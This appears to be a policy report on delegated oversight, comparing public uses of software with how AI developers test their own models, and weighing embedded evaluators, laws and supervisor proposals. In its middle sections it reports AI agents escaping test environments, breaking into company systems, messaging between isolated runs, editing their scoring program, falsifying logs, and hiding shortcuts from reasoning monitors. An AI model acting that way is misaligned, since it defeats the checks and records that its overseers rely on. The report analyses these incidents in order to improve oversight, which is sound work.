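The savings will be harder to measure. Most of the spending in the pilot is on skin substitutes, which doctors use to treat wounds. Medicare's spending on them ranged from $143 a person in Ohio to $674 in Oklahoma, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*. But CMS introduced standard national payment rates for skin substitutes on the day WISeR began, so their cost would probably have fallen anyway. A fair test would compare the six states with similar states outside the pilot and count the patients who needed a treatment but did not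 get it.

### Which of these are delegated oversight

| Use | Who supplies or runs the system | Who could gain from a wrong answer | Kind of reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon evidence in court | Fujitsu and the Post Office | The Post Office, which recovered the money | Closest to delegated oversight |
| Transport rules | Google | Companies the rules cover, including Waymo | Automation, with a conflict of interest on driverless cars |
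| Elsa | The FDA, on Google's cloud | Drug companies, which do not control Elsa | Automation |
| SimplifAI | The NRC | Applicants, which do not control SimplifAI | Automation |
| AI-written reactor applications | Everstar and Microsoft | The applicant | Delegated oversight, if the regulator relies on the application's safety analysis |
| WISeR | Private contractors | The contractor | Outside the definition, but with a similar conflict of interest |

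Reactor applicants assessed their own risks long before language models existed. AI could deepen that delegation if it lets applicants submit longer, more polished applications faster than NRC staff can read them. The NRC might then have to use AI to review them, which would add the problem of one model checking another.

WISeR falls outside the definition of delegated oversight because doctors don't choose or pay the contractors who check their requests. The contractors' conflict of interest also gives them reasons to refuse too much, whereas Boeing's designees had reasons to approve too much.

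None of the current uses has lasted two years, so it is too early to tell whether human review will shrink as the theory of drift predicts. Horizon is better evidence of how long an error can last than of how often reliance on software goes wrong, because public bodies use accounting software every day without convicting innocent people.

### A supplier's influence after the sale

An agency that uses a company's model also depends on what the company later does to that model. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for "all lawful purposes," but the company refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional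 retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, as the government argued before the second ruling, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Other suppliers can also change their models, so replacing Anthropic would only give that influence to another company. Anthropic's lawyer argued at a hearing in May that the government can simply not buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk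 Label* (2026). An agency can do that only while it has another supplier or enough trained staff to do the work without one.

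## AI developers that test their own systems

A public agency can decline to buy an AI model it distrusts, but for the most capable models, it is mostly the developer that judges whether they are safe enough to sell. The developer's staff choose and run the tests, increasingly using the company's own models to help. Some companies have begun to give outside evaluators access under contract.

No public regulator ran these tests before the companies did, so the situation is more like the MMS's at Macondo than the FAA's with Boeing.

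### Who decides

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards for new models. The group's members all work for senior management, which can accept or reject their advice. A committee of the board oversees the decisions.

OpenAI's board has some protection from commercial pressure. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from the company before they let it restructure as a for-profit. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the most important one requires directors to consider only the company's mission, not its profits, when they decide on safety and security. That should make it easier for the committee to refuse a release if it hears about the problem.

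Other developers have written safety policies too. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared elements include a commitment to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the safeguards are ready. The developer usually decides whether that has happened.

### Models that check models

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes three stages in a model's life: research, use by staff, and release. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI keeps models in an environment cut off from the internet, because it does not yet trust their training alone to prevent harm. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's strongest models continually test that environment by working in groups to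 try to reach the internet or break through the barriers.

Acting as a mock attacker is a sensible job for an AI. Models of the same family tend to make the same mistakes. That is a weakness in a reviewer, but it can be useful in an attacker because it will probably try the same routes as the new model would. A breakout is also easy to verify.

A failed attempt is harder to interpret. The barrier may be sound, the models may have overlooked a gap, or a misaligned model may not have tried hard. OpenAI could partly tell these possibilities apart by leaving a known gap in a copy of the environment and seeing whether the models report it.

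Models can also interfere with the checks. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got around network restrictions and exchanged messages between runs that the company meant to keep separate. They broke into some of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also altered the program that scored them and falsified their activity logs, as Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues recount in *Who Can Say No?* (2026). An AI grader is of little use if the AI it grades can edit the results, so the records have to be kept where neither can change them.

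OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. They had full access to the company's systems, so access does not guarantee that a checker will recognise a problem quickly.

After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had got out of an outside evaluator's test environment and into real organisations' systems. If each case occupied one transcript, about one transcript in 35,000 contained a case. A person who read 300 transcripts at random would have had less than a 1% chance of seeing one. One person would need almost 12 working years to read all 141,000 at ten minutes each.

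At this scale a developer has to automate most of the reading. But Anthropic's routine checks apparently missed all four cases, and the late discovery of the fourth suggests that the special scan missed one at first. Nobody can tell from the scan alone how many cases remain undetected.

Another incident at OpenAI shows that automation can speed up detection without ensuring a quick response. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training exploited a badly configured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. A monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, 日本時事新聞 reported. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

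The company can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That would have shortened only the part of the delay that followed the order. If staff spent most of those hours working out what had happened and whether it was serious, a faster cutoff would have made little difference.

### Tests that cost the developer something

Companies sometimes act on their own bad results. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its model Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had never put a model at that level, and doing so committed it to stronger safeguards. In August, the company had revealed that it had paused part of its newest model's training for two weeks and that its largest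 planned training run was on hold.

Later that September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developers intend. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

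This is good evidence that a developer's own tests can stop a release, because the company gave up a product it had been about to sell. It is weaker evidence that they will do so reliably. OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny after the Hugging Face incident, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later, so the decision caused a delay rather than the loss of a whole generation of models. A company that quietly relaxed a standard to let a model through would also have little reason to announce it, so the public will hear mostly about the tests that worked.

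In October 2026, Google disclosed a mistake that outsiders would have struggled to discover. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone monitoring the model through its reasoning could have concluded that its behaviour had improved much more than it had.

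Google's staff could work out what had gone wrong because they had the training records and knew the model well, which is the best argument for letting developers do much of the testing. But the people who train a model also affect how easy it is to monitor, so a developer can accidentally spoil its own evidence, as this case also shows.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Self-testing depends on employees who will report bad results, sometimes to people outside the company. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust." The company said an investigation found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

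Part of the dispute concerns METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak said the company told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, and gave no further details. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

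Korbak, Wang and Balesni also wrote an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They explain that Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, deny being the source of a leak to the press, and worry that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. They argue that nobody at the company knows what is allowed if conduct that was normal one month is grounds for dismissal the next.

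Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company has good reasons to protect confidential information, and a conscientious safety researcher can still break a reasonable rule. METR had published its report on the incident in late August, so the dismissals didn't keep that investigation from the public.

Whoever is right, the dispute could still affect the next evaluation, because an employee who is unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. Some of Boeing's designees had a similar worry about what would happen if they reported pressure. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by writing down what staff may share and by having someone outside management review any decision to fire a person who deals with evaluators.

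### Evaluators who come by invitation

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. As the evaluation group Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, which an evaluator can't examine by questioning a model.

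In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the direction but said the details still needed work. Microsoft was also open to independent auditors. However, Rosenbacke and colleagues found no developer that had said who outside the company could stop anything.

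On November 16, OpenAI announced its first four embedded evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine OpenAI's controls (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. The other two are Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, and Transluce, a non-profit research lab.

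In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but found that the pilot fell short of what Altman had promised. He also described Goodfire's role as close to contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce published its terms, which makes it possible to see how much independence it has:

- It takes no payment from OpenAI, which supplies computing power, equipment and desks.
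- OpenAI approves the staff it sends, and decides whether to grant requests for more access.
- Transluce controls what its report concludes, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask it to remove confidential information.
- It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- The board's safety committee receives the full report, and Transluce can take disagreements to it.

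Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that the six-week arrangement does not give it access comparable to an employee's. Transluce will tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.

The rule on internal models matters most. The main cause of the Hugging Face incident was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. If Transluce found signs of similar behaviour in such a model, it could tell the board committee but not publish the result. METR did publish a report on the July incident, so OpenAI is willing to allow publication in some cases, but it decides which ones.

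Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, though it may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. After the dismissals, a written procedure should at least make it clearer to staff what they can safely discuss. But it also gives OpenAI a say over whether Apollo can publish the kind of evidence that would have been most useful in the MCAS case.

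Unpaid evaluators can have other reasons to please a developer. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that evaluators are already captured through their donors, their job prospects and their need for future access. Bak-Coleman examined independence rules from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, and found that their check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. The rules also can't stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited to do another.

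That last concern applies to Transluce's pilot. Transluce expects to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment with broader access, on terms it has not yet settled with OpenAI. Like a plant in Gujarat, OpenAI can therefore read the last report before choosing its next auditor. This doesn't show that Transluce will go easy on the company, and a lenient report would damage the reputation Transluce depends on.

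Staff moves between evaluators and developers are harder to interpret. Balesni helped found Apollo before joining OpenAI, the kind of link that worries Bak-Coleman, yet Balesni later accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. People who make such moves may bring sympathy for the company, but they also bring knowledge that few others have, and banning the moves entirely would leave very few people qualified to do the work. OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods.

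More than 100 researchers and other practitioners set out stricter conditions in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators not to be owned by AI companies, do other significant business with them, or receive payment that depends on what they find. Under these conditions, a developer could still choose its evaluator, pay it a flat fee, and choose a different one next time.

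Even a fully independent evaluator may have poor tests or little influence. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported questions about the state of the science and the field's independence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

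### What the law requires

Two important laws largely leave developers to check their own systems. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that shows how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, according to the website TensorFeed. A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply, but it would miss a dangerous model trained with less.

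The European Union's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published one document explaining how it meets both the California law and the EU's code of practice, including how it assesses its own models. This self-assessment is the same form of delegated oversight as the safety management systems that American offshore companies must run.

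OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models it has released and, in some cases, models its staff use internally. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were still in training and testing, so the framework may not have covered them. OpenAI wrote the framework before it understood what those agents had done, and plans to update it as the company's processes and the rules change.

Publishing a safety framework is still useful because outsiders can compare what a company does with what it promised. But the framework doesn't give them the evidence to judge whether a particular model passed.

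Members of Congress have proposed going much further. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in Transformer, lists three major proposals as of December 4, 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the proposals is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

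Government evaluators would not owe their jobs to the developer, but if they only read its test results, they could still depend on its knowledge, as the FAA's engineers seem to have depended on Boeing's. They would be much harder to mislead if they ran their own tests, on models and at times the government chose.

### Licensed regulators and outside supervisors

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose a market in private regulators. Governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, they argue, but if industry writes them, private companies end up making choices that belong to voters. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, would divide the work as follows:

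1. The government sets the result it wants, such as a low rate of accidents among driverless cars.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show they achieve this result.
3. Each AI company has to buy regulation from one of them.
4. The government audits the private regulators against the result, and sets rules for how they compete.

Competition should encourage regulators to invent better ways of checking AI, perhaps using their own AI tools. But companies would choose and pay their regulators, as the plants in Gujarat did, and a strict regulator could lose clients to a lenient one. Clark has an interest in the design because he works for Anthropic, which might have to buy these services. His interest is a reason to examine the incentives closely, but not to dismiss the idea.

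Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that participating companies pay into a shared pool instead of each paying its own supervisor. An independent body would use the pool to fund a supervisor inside each company. A concern would go first to a named senior manager, then to the company's board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. After the last step, the supervisor, who would not report to the chief executive, could forbid the company to start a very large training run, release a model above a stated capability level, or let agents work outside a closed environment.

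Their model is bank supervision, in which the supervisor doesn't depend on the bank for pay and has increasingly severe powers. They admit that such powers don't guarantee action. The Swiss financial regulator had concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Starting with a contract, as they suggest, would also be difficult because a developer would have to give an outsider the power to halt its work while its competitors carried on. They expect a lasting system to need a law.

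| Arrangement | Who selects the checker | Who pays | Who can dismiss the checker | Can the checker stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | The developer | The developer | The developer | Only if management agrees |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | Transluce, with OpenAI's approval | OpenAI pays no fee but covers some costs | OpenAI controls access and future invitations | No |
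| Private regulators (Hadfield and Clark) | The developer, among licensed regulators | The developer | The developer could switch, and the government controls licences | Depends on the powers the government grants |
| Supervisor (Rosenbacke and colleagues) | Someone other than the developer | A pool that all the developers fund | Not the developer | Yes, on a published list of grounds |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The government | Presumably the government | The government | The government could block the model |

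The main objection to private regulators is that the companies could capture them too. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would audit the regulators. A regulator that attracted clients by being lenient would get worse results, and the government could refuse to license it.

That answer is fairly convincing for harms that happen often, because a government can count fraudulent payments or car accidents and compare one regulator's clients with another's. It is much less convincing for rare disasters, where a clean record is weak evidence. There, the government would have to test the regulators by planting faults and rechecking their work. It would need skilled staff, though far fewer than it would need to evaluate every model itself.

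Public regulators can be captured too, as the disputes over the 737 MAX's rudder cable and the 787's lightning protection suggest. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that the question of who should watch the supervisor has no final answer, and they propose a smaller step that a developer could take immediately. For each new model, the developer would publish how long the model took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose scope was set in advance. Neither figure measures safety, since a long review can miss a fault that a short one would catch. But comparing the figures across models would show whether review time was shrinking as models arrived faster, years before an accident could reveal it.
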